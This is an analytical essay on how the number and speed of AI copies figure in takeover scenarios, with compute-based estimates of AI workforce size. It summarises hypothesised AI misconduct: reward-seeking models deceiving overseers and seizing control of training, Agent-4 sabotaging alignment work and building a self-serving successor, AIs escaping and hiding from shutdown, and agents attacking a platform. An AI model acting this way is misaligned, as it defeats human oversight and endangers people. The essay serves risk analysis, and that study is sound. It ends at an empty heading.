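# Numbers and speed in AI takeover scenarios: many fast copies, workforce estimates and the limits of single-agent tests

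## What does it mean to run millions of fast copies of an AI?

A company that offers an AI model runs many copies of it at once. Each copy, or instance, is a running session that works on its own task, normally with no connection to the others. With enough chips, a company can run millions of copies, and each can work through a problem faster than a person would. Several writers on AI risk think that copies no cleverer than a skilled human could be dangerous because of their number and speed alone. To judge whether they are right, it helps to know how computers run these models and to distinguish a few quantities that people often conflate when they discuss "powerful AI".

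### Why copies are cheap

A model starts out as a network of simple processing units with adjustable connections. During training, a program feeds the network a huge number of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections when the network makes an error. These strengths are called weights, and when training ends the developer has a very large file of them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, the main stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

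Running a trained model is called inference. Software splits the user's text into tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. According to an article in ACM Queue, a magazine for software engineers, the chips can process all of that input in one parallel step but must produce the output one token at a time. Running a second copy of the model does not make the first copy finish its answer sooner.

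Running a trained model doesn't change its weights, so a thousand sessions can use the same weights at once, each with its own context (the text it has received and written so far). A company can add another copy whenever it has the chips and electricity to run it, without the years of training that a new surgeon needs.

*Train once, deploy many*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, gives tens of thousands of chips as a common figure for training a leading model and a few dozen for running each instance. At 50 chips per instance, a cluster of 50,000 chips could hold about a thousand instances. It could run many more sessions than that, because the chips that hold one copy of the weights usually serve many sessions in the same pass.

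After an AI model is trained, the chips used to train it can run copies of it, and this available capacity is sometimes called a training overhang. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, expects that the resources used to train a powerful future model could run millions of instances of it. The Cold Takes blog post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* describes a scenario with enough capacity to run several hundred million copies for about a year each.

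These figures depend heavily on how much computation each copy uses per task. Toby Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, points out that if developers get better results by using 100 times as much computing power on each task, the same chips can run only 1% as many tasks at once, or the same number at a hundredth of the speed. Either way, the amount of work done per day falls by a factor of 100. Ord was writing about a possible future, but part of it has arrived. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes much of the recent gain in capability to extra computation at the time of use. An estimate of the number of copies that assumes short answers requiring little computation will therefore be too high for hard problems.

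Because AI models are easy to copy, doubling a developer's computing power can more than double its output, according to a derivation by Epoch AI. Let T be the computing power used for training and I the computing power used for inference. Epoch AI assumes that doubling I doubles output, because twice as many copies can run. It also assumes that developers can trade one use for the other, so that dividing T by some factor x and multiplying I by x^c leaves output unchanged. Output is then proportional to I × T^c. Epoch AI's earlier work suggests that c is around 1, with a lot of uncertainty. Doubling both T and I multiplies output by 2^(1+c), which is four when c is 1, because there are twice as many copies and each does twice as much with the same computing power.

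Epoch AI acknowledges that the swap works only over a few orders of magnitude. The assumption about doubling I is at least as questionable. Twice as many copies will answer twice as many unrelated customer queries, but they won't necessarily finish a joint project in half the time.

Operators can copy an AI's memory state as well as its weights. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), stresses that a computer program's memory state also copies perfectly. Suppose one instance has spent a week learning a company's software. The operator can save it at that point, start 500 more from the same state, halt them when the work runs out and resume them a month later. Each of the 500 begins with the week's experience, which an employer can't copy from one human worker to another.

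### Skill, speed and number

Amodei's essay describes "powerful AI" as a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. It would take in information and act at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, and millions of instances would run at once, on unrelated tasks or together. Amodei sums this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", a phrase that conveys the skill and the number of copies but not their speed.

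A copy's skill is the range of tasks it can do, given reasonable time. Its serial speed is how fast it gets through steps that must be done in order, measured in tokens per second or as a multiple of human thinking speed. Multiplying serial speed by the number of copies running at the same time roughly gives throughput, the total output of all the copies per unit of time. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company could deploy about a million copies of a superintelligent model at 50 times human thinking speed. That is the same throughput as 50 million copies at human speed.

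Multiples of human speed need some care, because sources assume different human speeds. AI 2027 equates its 50-fold speed with 500 words per second, which implies a human speed of 10 words per second. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* assumes humans think at about 380 words per minute, or a little over 6 per second. At that human speed, AI 2027's copies would be almost 80 times as fast as a person.

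Throughput is the easiest of these quantities to estimate from outside a company, because it follows from the stock of chips. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* calculates that the chips in place at the end of 2025 could serve between 500 million and 20 billion output tokens per second from one recent open model, depending on how much text each request involves. The same throughput could come from a huge number of slow copies or a smaller number of fast ones, and this difference can be irrelevant or almost decisive, depending on the job.

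In one year, 1,000 copies of an AI running at human speed would do 1,000 years of human-speed work, and so would 10 equally skilled copies running at 100 times human speed.

| Job | 1,000 copies at human speed | 10 copies at 100 times human speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 separate tasks, each a year of work | All done after one year | All done after one year, the first ten within four days |
| One chain of dependent steps, ten years of work | Ten years | 37 days |
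| The same chain, if five of the ten years are waiting for laboratory results | Ten years | Five years and 18 days |

When each step depends on the one before it, 999 of the slow copies have nothing useful to do. Speed stops helping in cases like the laboratory one, which is why Amodei's list includes the caveat that a fast model may still have to wait for the physical world or for slower software.

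*Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) considers whether the faster of two programs is more intelligent if both respond identically to every input. If everything speeds up together and there is no external clock, there is no net effect. If only the program speeds up, it can reason longer before each decision is due, and its decisions improve, though possibly only up to some limit. Speed is therefore an advantage only relative to something slower. In a conflict with people, that would be the people, who need days or weeks to notice a problem, meet about it and agree on a response.

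### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew similar distinctions in *Superintelligence* (2014), and most later writing uses Bostrom's terms. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (Trazzi and Yampolskiy, 2018) quotes the definitions. A speed superintelligence "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster". A collective superintelligence is made up of many smaller intellects whose overall performance across many very general domains "vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system". A quality superintelligence is "at least as fast as a human mind and vastly qualitatively smarter".

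Bostrom illustrates speed with a simulated human brain that runs on fast hardware but need not have any thought beyond the original brain's ability. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) reproduces the passage, in which such a mind, running at 10,000 times normal speed, reads a book in a few seconds and writes a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. To this mind, a dropped teacup would seem to take hours to fall. At a million times normal speed, it would do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day.

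A corporation is the nearest familiar case of the collective form. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent?* notes that a company can design every part of a smartphone, which no individual could, because the job divides into pieces small enough for one person. But no number of employees could write an operating system in one minute. Ten thousand average physicists would probably also have failed to invent general relativity, because they lacked the necessary quality of thought.

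*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book *Superintelligence*, suggests that a fast system can do anything a comparable collective can do, at least as well. For example, a person running at ten times normal speed finds a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching in parallel find it only a little sooner than one person would. The group also has to spend effort on communication. One fast system could try varied approaches in turn, which is the guide's answer to the objection that groups bring a variety of approaches. That objection is weaker still for copies of a single model, because they all start from the same weights.

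A million fast copies of a human-level model would combine Bostrom's speed and collective forms of superintelligence to some degree, without any advantage in quality. They would not automatically count as superintelligent, since Bostrom set the bar for the collective form well above any existing human organisation. For Genewein and colleagues, a superintelligence must reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years, and must do it in perhaps a tenth of the time. They allow that such a system might consist of millions of instances. On their definition, then, number and speed may be part of what makes a system superintelligent, and asking whether "the model" is superintelligent can be the wrong question if "the model" means one copy.

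### Takeover scenarios and capability evaluations

A takeover scenario is a step-by-step account of how AI systems could gain power that people cannot take back. It overlaps with what policy documents call loss of control. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the International AI Safety Report's definition, in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. A takeover scenario need not be a forecast. Cold Takes, for instance, assumes that AI systems with roughly human abilities have turned against people, and examines whether they could win.

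A capability evaluation tests what a model can do. Usually one agent, meaning one copy of the model with access to tools such as a web browser or a command line, attempts a set of tasks within a fixed limit on time or tokens, and the evaluator records how many it completes. The evaluation group METR uses mostly software tasks and measures how long each takes a skilled human. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on pieces of its own staff's work, according to its *Our latest work*. Developers and governments rely on such tests when deciding whether a model is safe to release. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how outsiders might detect a loss of control, finds that current safety practice consists mostly of evaluations in controlled laboratory conditions before deployment.

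The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns of an "evaluation gap", in which models often do better on tests than in practical use because the tests leave out much of the mess of real work. Tests can also understate what a model could do when many fast copies of it run at once. A model that completes 60% of the tasks in an evaluation would get the same score whether its developer had enough chips for ten copies or ten million. The score would also stay the same if every copy ran 50 times faster, provided the evaluation limits tokens and not hours. Yet in takeover scenarios that rest on many fast copies, whether people could keep control depends on the number and speed of those copies.

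## Which takeover stories depend on many fast copies?

One can test how much a takeover story depends on numbers and speed by retelling it with a single copy running at human speed and looking for the step that fails. The best-known stories differ mostly in how skilled each copy is. The retold story fails almost immediately if the copy is only as capable as a good employee, but much of it still works if the copy can out-think everyone alive.

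### Hundreds of millions of remote workers

Of these stories, Holden Karnofsky's 2022 post on Cold Takes assumes the least skill, with each copy able to do more or less any intellectual task that a person could do remotely from a computer. Karnofsky simply supposes that the copies coordinate to overthrow people. His follow-up, *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*, argues that disaster is likely by default if today's methods lead directly to powerful enough systems and nobody takes specific countermeasures.

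Earlier writers mostly assumed that AI would win because it was superintelligent. Bostrom's AI, for example, can invent weapons and make plans that no human would think of. Karnofsky finds this plausible but thinks the danger doesn't depend on it. The several hundred million copies in the scenario would be over 1,000 times the workforce of Intel or Google, over 100 times the active and reserve personnel of the US armed forces, and 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. Copies that do skilled work can earn money to rent more chips, and they can research ways to run more copies on each chip, so there could soon be billions of copies. Speed plays little part in his argument, because he treats each copy as roughly equal to one person.

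Karnofsky compares these copies to a fast-growing population on another planet, about as large as Earth's and full of highly skilled people who want to bring down our civilisation but can reach it only through the internet. Karnofsky thinks we should worry about those people, and so about a similar number of AIs without bodies. This is a good answer to the claim that an enemy without a body is harmless, since the people on the other planet could still trade, recruit helpers and operate machines from a distance. But it leaves out the AIs' main weakness, which is that their computers are on Earth, in buildings that people own and can cut off from the electricity supply.

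An appendix to the post deals with this weakness in two cases. In the first, companies create enormous numbers of AIs because they are profitable. The AIs spread through the economy and perhaps come to operate vehicles, robots and military equipment. They mostly behave well while they wait for an opportunity, much as a discontented population doesn't attack its government until it has a real chance of winning. People notice scattered incidents but keep using AI. The AIs need what Karnofsky calls an "AI headquarters", property where they can run servers without fear of shutdown. They might get it through human allies or by hiding their activity on a company's own machines.

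With only one copy, this first case fails at nearly every step. A single remote worker can't develop weapons, run businesses and recruit allies at once. Its usefulness doesn't protect it either, because an owner who switches it off loses only one worker. A society that switched off several hundred million of them would lose a large part of its economy, so it might wait too long to do it.

In the second case, people are cautious and allow human-level AI only a tiny share of the world's computing power. Karnofsky thinks this could be even more dangerous in many ways, and uses the researcher Carl Shulman's image of "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". Anyone who could rent enough chips could create a large population of AIs. A single AI that escaped could make a few copies of itself, find some human helpers, earn money and rent more servers, with few other AIs competing for them.

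This story starts with one copy, but the takeover requires many. An escaped AI that couldn't multiply would add only one skilled criminal to the many already on the internet. So the number of chips the AI can get access to matters more than the number of copies at the start. Karnofsky's support for the escape itself is thin, mainly a general impression that computer systems are full of security holes that reasonably competent people can find. The AI would also have to stay hidden while it was weakest and a few people could still stop it.

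### One motive, shared by every copy

Karnofsky took the figures for this population from Ajeya Cotra's report on how much computing power human-level AI would need. Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022) begins with training and explains how a company might produce an AI with a reason to seize power.

In Cotra's scenario, an imaginary company called Magma trains a single network, Alex, on a wide variety of difficult tasks, including software development, novel-writing and forecasting. Human feedback and other measures of performance determine Alex's reward. Magma takes the obvious safety precautions as long as they don't take much time or money. Cotra considers this training approach the most straightforward route to transformative AI, because it needs very little technical innovation.

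Training rewards whatever looks good to the people giving feedback, so Alex can get a higher score by learning what they want to see, and sometimes by deceiving them. As long as they can notice bad behaviour and lower the reward, Alex gets more reward by behaving well. That would change if Alex could take control of the rewards before anyone understood what it was planning. Taking control would then earn more reward than good behaviour could, and Magma couldn't train the tendency away afterwards because it would no longer control the training.

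Alex's motive for a takeover doesn't depend on the number of copies, but its opportunity does. When Magma puts many copies to work on research, science and technology begin to advance faster than people can follow, and Alex handles more and more of the work that keeps Magma running. A single copy with the skill of a human expert would have very little chance of success, so its best policy would be to keep behaving well.

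Copying also makes a flaw in training matter more. If Magma trains a dishonest model and runs a million copies, all of them have the same weights and the same tendency to be dishonest, whereas hiring a dishonest engineer gives a firm only one dishonest employee. That alone wouldn't make the copies act together, but it would remove the protection an organisation usually gets from hiring people with different characters.

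### The plot of AI 2027

AI 2027 gives numbers for each stage of its story. In September 2027, a fictional American company called OpenBrain has a model named Agent-4. A single copy running at human speed is already better at AI research than any human, and OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies at about 50 times human speed. Each copy does about a year of thinking in a week.

In the story, the copies do as much thinking as 15 million people would, but they make algorithmic progress only about 50 times faster because they share a limited supply of chips for experiments. Skill makes a large difference too. Six months earlier, OpenBrain had 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which could write code as well as the best human engineer but had weaker judgement about what research to pursue, and they made progress only four times faster. These figures are assumptions, but they show that even people who expect very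 rapid progress don't expect results to grow in line with the headcount.

In the story, Agent-4's training rewarded success at tasks much more reliably than honesty, so it likes making progress in AI and treats OpenBrain's rules as a nuisance. Individual copies don't mind being shut down, since this happens all the time in ordinary work, but the population tries to preserve itself and extend its influence for the same reasons that human organisations do. OpenBrain's staff routinely say "Agent-4 thinks" when they mean the whole collection of copies. The threat therefore comes from the copies acting as an organisation, and doesn't require strong goals in any single copy.

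OpenBrain's researchers find signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Someone leaks their memo to the press. With a Chinese rival only two months behind, a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using the model. Agent-4 runs at 50 times human speed, so if officials deliberate for a month, each copy has more than four years to think. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) describes a version in which two other American companies are one month behind OpenBrain. If AIs in that world also ran at 50 times human speed, a one-month lead would still put OpenBrain's AIs years ahead in thinking time.

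Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve its own interests rather than OpenBrain's. By November, 400,000 copies of Agent-5 share a common memory. They advise senior officials, who come to depend on them and talk to them for hours every day. By the middle of 2028, the copies have lived through a century in six months, at about 200 times human speed. Agent-5 also directs the construction of factories and weapons. The American and Chinese AIs eventually agree on a joint successor, and people believe the agreement is a peace settlement. In 2030 the successor kills nearly everyone.

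AI 2027 says its plot would still make sense if Agent-5 were no better at politics, strategy and charm than a typical corporate lobbyist. That is plausible, because 400,000 copies could advise every important official at once, at any hour, with each copy drawing on what the others had learned. No lobbying firm can do this. But the claim covers only political skills. The story still relies on Agent-4 being superhuman at research, since it has to solve a problem that OpenBrain's scientists have failed to solve, without the humans or the older AIs that monitor it finding out.

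If OpenBrain ran one copy of Agent-4 at 50 times human speed, it would do the work of about 50 excellent researchers. The company's own staff and the older models could probably read most of that work, and developing the successor would take much longer. If OpenBrain ran all 300,000 copies at human speed, they would still produce more research than anyone could read, but they would have only a month to think while the company deliberated for a month. OpenBrain would have a better chance of reaching a decision before the next model was ready.

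AI 2027 says that Agent-5 could plausibly attempt an open coup in December 2027, when hundreds of thousands of superhuman copies are already running. In the scenario it waits, because people could probably still shut it down, and it spends the next two years gaining control of factories, weapons and institutions. So even here, a huge population of copies in a datacentre needs some protection from shutdown before an open attack. Karnofsky's AIs also lack that protection at the beginning.

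### The country of geniuses

In his January 2026 essay describing a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", Amodei asks readers to imagine 50 million people, each much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appearing somewhere in the world in about 2027. He casts the reader as the national security adviser of a major state, who has to decide what to worry about. He thinks the country would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to, by military force or through influence.

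The essay is inconsistent about speed. It defines powerful AI as working at 10 to 100 times human speed, but a later passage mentions AI systems that operate hundreds of times faster than people, and the same passage says the country can take ten cognitive actions for each one of ours. This doesn't weaken the argument much, because the country would be ahead of every government at any of these speeds, and its 50 million geniuses would make it formidable even at human speed.

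Amodei considers the best possible counterargument to the claim that his AI geniuses could take over to be that they have no bodies. He replies that they could take control of existing robots and vehicles or design new ones, and that people already do a lot on behalf of others they have never met. Most of the uncertainty is about whether the geniuses would choose to take over. Amodei rejects the view that training inevitably makes AI systems seek power, and thinks that people who hold it have mistaken a vague argument about incentives for proof. But models already behave in strange ways that nobody intended, and he expects that some of this behaviour could become persistent and destructive.

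Amodei's later essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) doubles the population of AI geniuses to 100 million. Ten million each could work on military strategy, drone manufacture, weapons research, intelligence and general science, leaving half the population for other work. A nation with this many geniuses, facing one whose AI was three years behind, might be like Second World War Marines facing medieval swordsmen. The danger in this passage comes from a government using the geniuses against other countries, which doesn't require the geniuses to have goals of their own.

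A single genius couldn't divide its labour this way. Even at 100 times human speed, one copy would do only a hundred years of brilliant work in a year, while the country of 100 million, at ten times human speed, would do a billion years of it. One copy might still make an important discovery, but it couldn't run a war effort, because the state relying on it would have to choose between using it for strategy and using it for drones.

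Neither population figure comes with a calculation, and the choice to stop at the size of a country is open to question. Readers can picture a threat from 50 million geniuses, and governments might conceivably contain it. If chip production kept growing, the population could become thousands of times larger and much faster, and comparing it with a human country would no longer be useful. Serious harm might also begin long before the population reached 50 million.

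*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) is concerned with that earlier stage. The essay responds to an incident in July 2026 in which a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation. Amodei fears that in 6 to 12 months a more capable but no better aligned swarm could take over the entire internet and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This would fall short of a world takeover, and it wouldn't require every agent to be a genius. A single misbehaving agent would usually be a problem for one company's security team, but a swarm could cause trouble in more places than defenders could deal with at once.

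### When quality does most of the work

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, treat quality of thought as the most important factor in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They expect a superintelligence to defeat humanity roughly as a chess program defeats an amateur, who can't predict the program's moves but can be quite sure of losing. In the book's illustrative story, many copies of a fictional AI, Sable, run at once before it becomes superintelligent. But the general argument doesn't depend on the copies, because a mind so far beyond ours could presumably obtain whatever copies, money and human help it needed.

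The institute's online statement of the same case, *The Problem*, explains why AI might not stay at human level long enough for the number of copies to matter. Once people have automated a mental task, computers have generally gone on to do it far better, faster and on a far larger scale than humans. In the board game Go, AI went within a year from never having won a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. AlphaGo Zero, which learned without any record of human games, took three days to go from knowing nothing about Go to far surpassing every human player.

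AlphaGo Zero is a less clear example of quality than it looks, because its skill came from playing millions of games against itself in those three days. A person who played ten games a day would need more than 270 years to play a million. Go also has an exact rule for deciding who has won, so the program could learn something from every game. Politics, medicine and war give much slower and less certain feedback, so AI might spend longer near human level in those fields.

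The two kinds of story differ on how long this period lasts. If AI passes through human level in a few weeks, there will be little time to build up several hundred million copies at that level, and the danger will come from the more capable AI that follows. If it takes several years, Karnofsky's scenario has time to unfold, but people would also have time to study the systems and improve their defences. One commenter on *The Problem* guessed that three years of work on near-human AI, before it became obviously superintelligent, would make a takeover about a third as likely.

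### Does Karnofsky's argument need such large numbers?

A critic can accept that AI might defeat humanity and still think that the outcome depends little on having hundreds of millions of copies. Karnofsky's second case begins with a single AI. A population that large might also be hard to use. A manager who suddenly gained a million employees would need to invent jobs for them and a hierarchy to supervise them, and new products would still have to go through physical testing, manufacture and regulatory approval. The first company to develop human-level AI might have only a year or two to organise all this before its competitors caught up. Governments in an arms race might also give AI systems guarded sites and control of weapons, so the AIs would have a headquarters without having to outnumber anyone.

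The critic is right that the exact figure doesn't matter much. If each copy needed 100 times as much computing power as Karnofsky assumed, there would be several million copies instead of several hundred million, which is still more than the number of people in the US armed forces. But at a thousandth of the original estimate, the AIs would be about as numerous as the employees of a large technology company such as Intel, and nobody worries that a workforce of that size will take over the world. Karnofsky's central claim is about a hostile population roughly as large as humanity, or larger. If the population is much smaller, the AIs would need another advantage, such as rapid growth, weapons that people hand over to them, or skill well beyond the human level.

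The best reply on Karnofsky's behalf is that large numbers remove the need to assume superintelligence, so a reader who doubts that any machine will out-think the best humans can still take the argument seriously. I think that is a meaningful gain, but Karnofsky has to assume instead that enough chips will be available and that the copies will work together against people. The second assumption is part of the argument's premise.

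| Story | Skill of one copy | Copies and speed | Main source of the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold Takes, many AIs | A skilled remote worker | Several hundred million, at roughly human speed | Numbers |
| Cold Takes, few AIs | A skilled remote worker | One at first, then as many as it can find chips for | The ability to multiply |
| Cotra | Expert at a wide variety of tasks | Many, once the company deploys the model | A motive from training, with numbers providing the opportunity |
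| AI 2027 | Better than any human at AI research | 300,000 at 50 times human speed, then 400,000 of a better model | Quality, speed and numbers together |
| Amodei | Better than a Nobel Prize winner | 50 million, at ten times human speed or more | Quality and numbers |
| *The Problem* | Far beyond any human | No particular number | Quality |

None of these stories depends on speed alone. Speed matters most in AI 2027, where officials take weeks to make the crucial decisions and the AIs can do years of work in that time.

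## How is the size of an AI workforce calculated from computing power?

Every estimate of the size of an AI workforce divides the computation available by the computation one worker needs. Computation is usually measured in FLOPs, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. Outsiders can estimate the available computation fairly well from chip sales. Estimating how much computation equals a day of a person's work is much harder, and most of the disagreement is about that. By varying this figure alone, Epoch AI gets estimates from 100,000 to 80 million workers for the same company's chips.

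### From the brain to 300 million copies

Karnofsky's estimate of several hundred million copies comes from a footnote in the Cold Takes post. He assumes that training the first human-level AI takes 10^30 FLOP and that running one copy takes 10^14 FLOP per second. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 10^16 seconds. A year has about 32 million seconds, so the computing power used to train the AI could run one copy for about 300 million years, or about 300 million copies for a year each.

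Karnofsky adapted both inputs from Cotra's 2020 report, which uses facts about biology as "anchors" for guessing what a human-level AI would need. Cotra starts with the amount of computation the brain seems to do each second and assumes that an AI with similar abilities would need roughly as much to run. This also suggests how large the network would be. Larger networks need more training examples, so Cotra extrapolates from existing networks to estimate the number of examples, then multiplies it by the computation needed for each. That computation depends on how long the AI has to act before it gets feedback on how well it did. Under the "short horizon" anchor, which Karnofsky uses, feedback comes within seconds or minutes. If it came only after the AI had pursued a plan for months, training would take vastly more computation.

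Karnofsky chose numbers that describe a world in which human-level AI arrives early, rather than the report's central estimates. He assumes that running the AI takes about a tenth of the computing power in the central estimate, and that training it takes about ten times what the report expected to be available in 2036. Even the report's short-horizon estimates imply about a 70% chance that training would need more than he assumes. He says the central estimates would give more copies, because a developer that needs more computing power to train an AI has more available to run it afterward.

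The computing power needed to run each AI worker is the less certain of the two inputs. Nobody knows how much computation the brain does, let alone how much an AI would need to match it. Karnofsky had no AI worker to measure in 2022, so he had little choice but to base his estimate on the brain.

### Training text as years of thought

A 2023 forecast of language models in 2030 based its calculation on measurements of real models rather than on the brain. To produce each token, a model passes its input through the whole network once, called a forward pass. For GPT-3, released by OpenAI in 2020, a forward pass takes about 3.5 × 10^11 FLOP. Training it took about 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP, enough for 900 billion forward passes. If people think at 380 words a minute and a word is 1.33 tokens, human thought runs at about 500 tokens a minute. At that pace, 900 billion tokens would take GPT-3 about 3,400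 years.

The size of the model cancels out of this calculation, because a larger model increases the computation needed for training and for running in the same proportion. Training on one token takes about as much computation as three forward passes, one to make a prediction and the equivalent of two to adjust the weights. The training overhang in years is therefore about three times the number of tokens in the training text, divided by the 263 million tokens a person would think in a year without sleep. A model trained on 30 trillion tokens would have an overhang of roughly 340,000 years.

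So a forecast of the overhang is mostly a forecast of how much text developers will train on. The 2023 forecast put the largest training run of 2030 at about 10^28 FLOP, some 33,000 times as much as GPT-3. It used the Chinchilla scaling law, a rule for dividing computing power between a larger model and more text, under which the amount of text grows with the square root of the computing power. That makes the overhang about 180 times larger than GPT-3's. GPT-3 was also about four times too big for the computing power used to train it, so a model of the right size would have had four times the overhang. Together these factors give an overhang of about 2.5 million years.

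Developers might run out of good text before then, and the overhang might grow only 8-fold instead of 180-fold. Or they might have models write new training text, which takes extra computing power and could push the growth to 300-fold. The forecaster settled on growth of about 100-fold and an overhang of 1.8 million years, with a range from 400,000 to 10 million. (With the correction for GPT-3's size, 100-fold growth comes to about 1.4 million years, but the difference is trivial compared with the range.) The range runs from the 25th to the 75th percentile of the forecast, which leaves a 50% chance that the true figure falls outside it.

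This estimate is far below Karnofsky's 300 million, partly because Karnofsky assumed a training run 100 times as large. Under the square-root rule, that would raise the overhang only tenfold, to 18 million years. The rest of the gap comes from the computing power each copy needs. Spreading 10^30 FLOP over 18 million years gives each copy about 1.8 × 10^15 FLOP per second, 18 times as much as Karnofsky assumed. Under the Chinchilla rule, a model that took so much computing power to train would also be large and need a lot to run. The 2023 forecast is more convincing here because its rule came from experiments on language models, although developers can depart from the rule by training smaller models on more text.

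The number of copies that can run at once is a separate figure from the total years of work, and it depends on how long the training run lasted. If the training run for the 2030 model took 1.2 years, its chips could run 1.5 million copies at human speed for as long as the developer kept them. *Counting AGIs*, a 2024 post comparing several ways to do this calculation, quotes an estimate that the developer of GPT-4 could run about 300,000 copies of it at once, each producing ten words a second. Together they would produce words as fast as 470,000 people thinking at 380 words a minute.

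Both the 2022 and the 2023 calculations count only the computing power of one training run. Copies that earn money could pay for more chips, so the estimates may be far too low. But rival companies close to having the same AI would want to keep their chips, and governments might stop them from renting any out. The 2023 forecast allowed for perhaps ten times as many copies if a developer had strong reasons to run them.

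### How many tokens make a worker?

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated how many "digital workers" OpenAI could deploy with GPT-5, counting only tasks that GPT-5 could already do. Its method was to divide the number of tokens OpenAI's models produce in a day by the number equivalent to one person's working day.

Epoch AI made two estimates of how many tokens OpenAI's models produce each day, one of them based on computing power. From press reports, it concluded that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100 chips and used about 44% of that computing power, or 480,000 H100-equivalents, to run models. Chips that serve a language model spend much of their time waiting for data, so Epoch AI assumed they reach only 5 to 30% of their rated speed, which comes to about 10^25 FLOP a day. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-5's size, so Epoch AI guessed that the model uses 50 to 300 billion weights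 for each token. At two operations per weight, the estimate comes to 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day.

The other way is to estimate from customer use. ChatGPT probably sent about 4 billion messages a day, which at 4,000 tokens each is 16 trillion tokens. Software that connects to the model directly might add another quarter, for a total of 20 trillion. Epoch AI combined the two approaches, and its median estimate was 19 trillion tokens a day.

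As a check, Epoch AI noted that Google's models were handling about 35 trillion tokens a day. This is weaker support than it looks because the total may include input as well as output. In 2026, Epoch AI said that a later Google total very likely included both, and it assumed eight input tokens for every output token. At that ratio, only about 4 trillion of the 35 trillion tokens would be output.

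The number of tokens in a working day is harder to estimate. A person who thinks at 380 words a minute for eight hours uses about 240,000 tokens. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by 240,000 gives 80 million workers, but only if a GPT-5 token accomplishes as much as a token of human thought, and that ratio varies a lot between tasks. For instance, GPT-5 can translate a document with far fewer tokens than a human translator would use in thinking.

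Epoch AI also looked at tasks that METR had timed skilled people on. GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens to finish a software task that takes a person an hour. An eight-hour day of work would therefore take 800,000 to 8 million tokens, and 19 trillion tokens would supply 2.4 to 24 million workers for a day. After combining this with the thinking-speed approach, Epoch AI settled on a median of 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

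Most of that interval comes from uncertainty about how many tokens equal a worker's day. Estimates of that number run from 240,000 to 8 million, a factor of 33, while estimates of OpenAI's daily output differ by a factor of 10. The 240,000 figure, which is based on the speed of human thought, is itself uncertain. People seem to think in fragments, and 380 words a minute is the rate for those fragments. Written out in full sentences, the same thoughts would come to about 4,200 words a minute, or about 2.7 million tokens per working day. That is inside the METR range, and it would give OpenAI about 7 million workers, matching Epoch AI's median. The match is partly luck, but it suggests that 80 million is too high.

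The estimate also depends on which tokens are counted. Milkweed's *Compute as People* cites METR's results on a set of AI research problems, where agents used an average of 29 million input tokens and 499,000 output tokens in each eight-hour run. If a worker-day is 499,000 output tokens, 19 trillion tokens amount to 38 million workers. If a worker-day includes input tokens as well, for a total of 29.5 million, the same 19 trillion amount to about 640,000 workers. Agents use so many input tokens because they reread the whole session each time they act. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, more than 85% of the tokens agents used in 2026 came from prompts that the system had already processed and stored, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*. Stored tokens cost much less than new ones. An estimate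 that uses total tokens on one side of the division and output tokens on the other can easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

Milkweed avoids the problem by using prices. In METR's software tasks, about $80 of model use at developers' prices did 13 hours of skilled work, or about $6 per hour of work. This was about half the price of renting an H100 for an hour, so Milkweed estimates that one H100 does the work of two experts on tasks that models can complete. The world had about 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2024, enough for 8 million experts if every chip ran models rather than training them. Milkweed compares this with a billion knowledge workers and concludes that AI could add about 1% to their number. But the chips can run all 168 hours of the week, while an office worker works about 40, so they would match about 34 million full-time workers, or more than 3%. Developers'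 prices also include some profit, so the estimate overstates the cost of computation and understates the workforce.

A rougher calculation, 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), assumes that a digital employee produces 57.6 million output tokens in a 160-hour month. That is about 2.9 million in an eight-hour day, well inside Epoch AI's range. Its headline figure is only 6.8 million such employees worldwide in early 2026. One of its methods starts from AI providers' revenue of roughly $90 billion a year, so it measures the labour customers were buying, which was less than the chips could have supplied.

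### The brain method on the same chips

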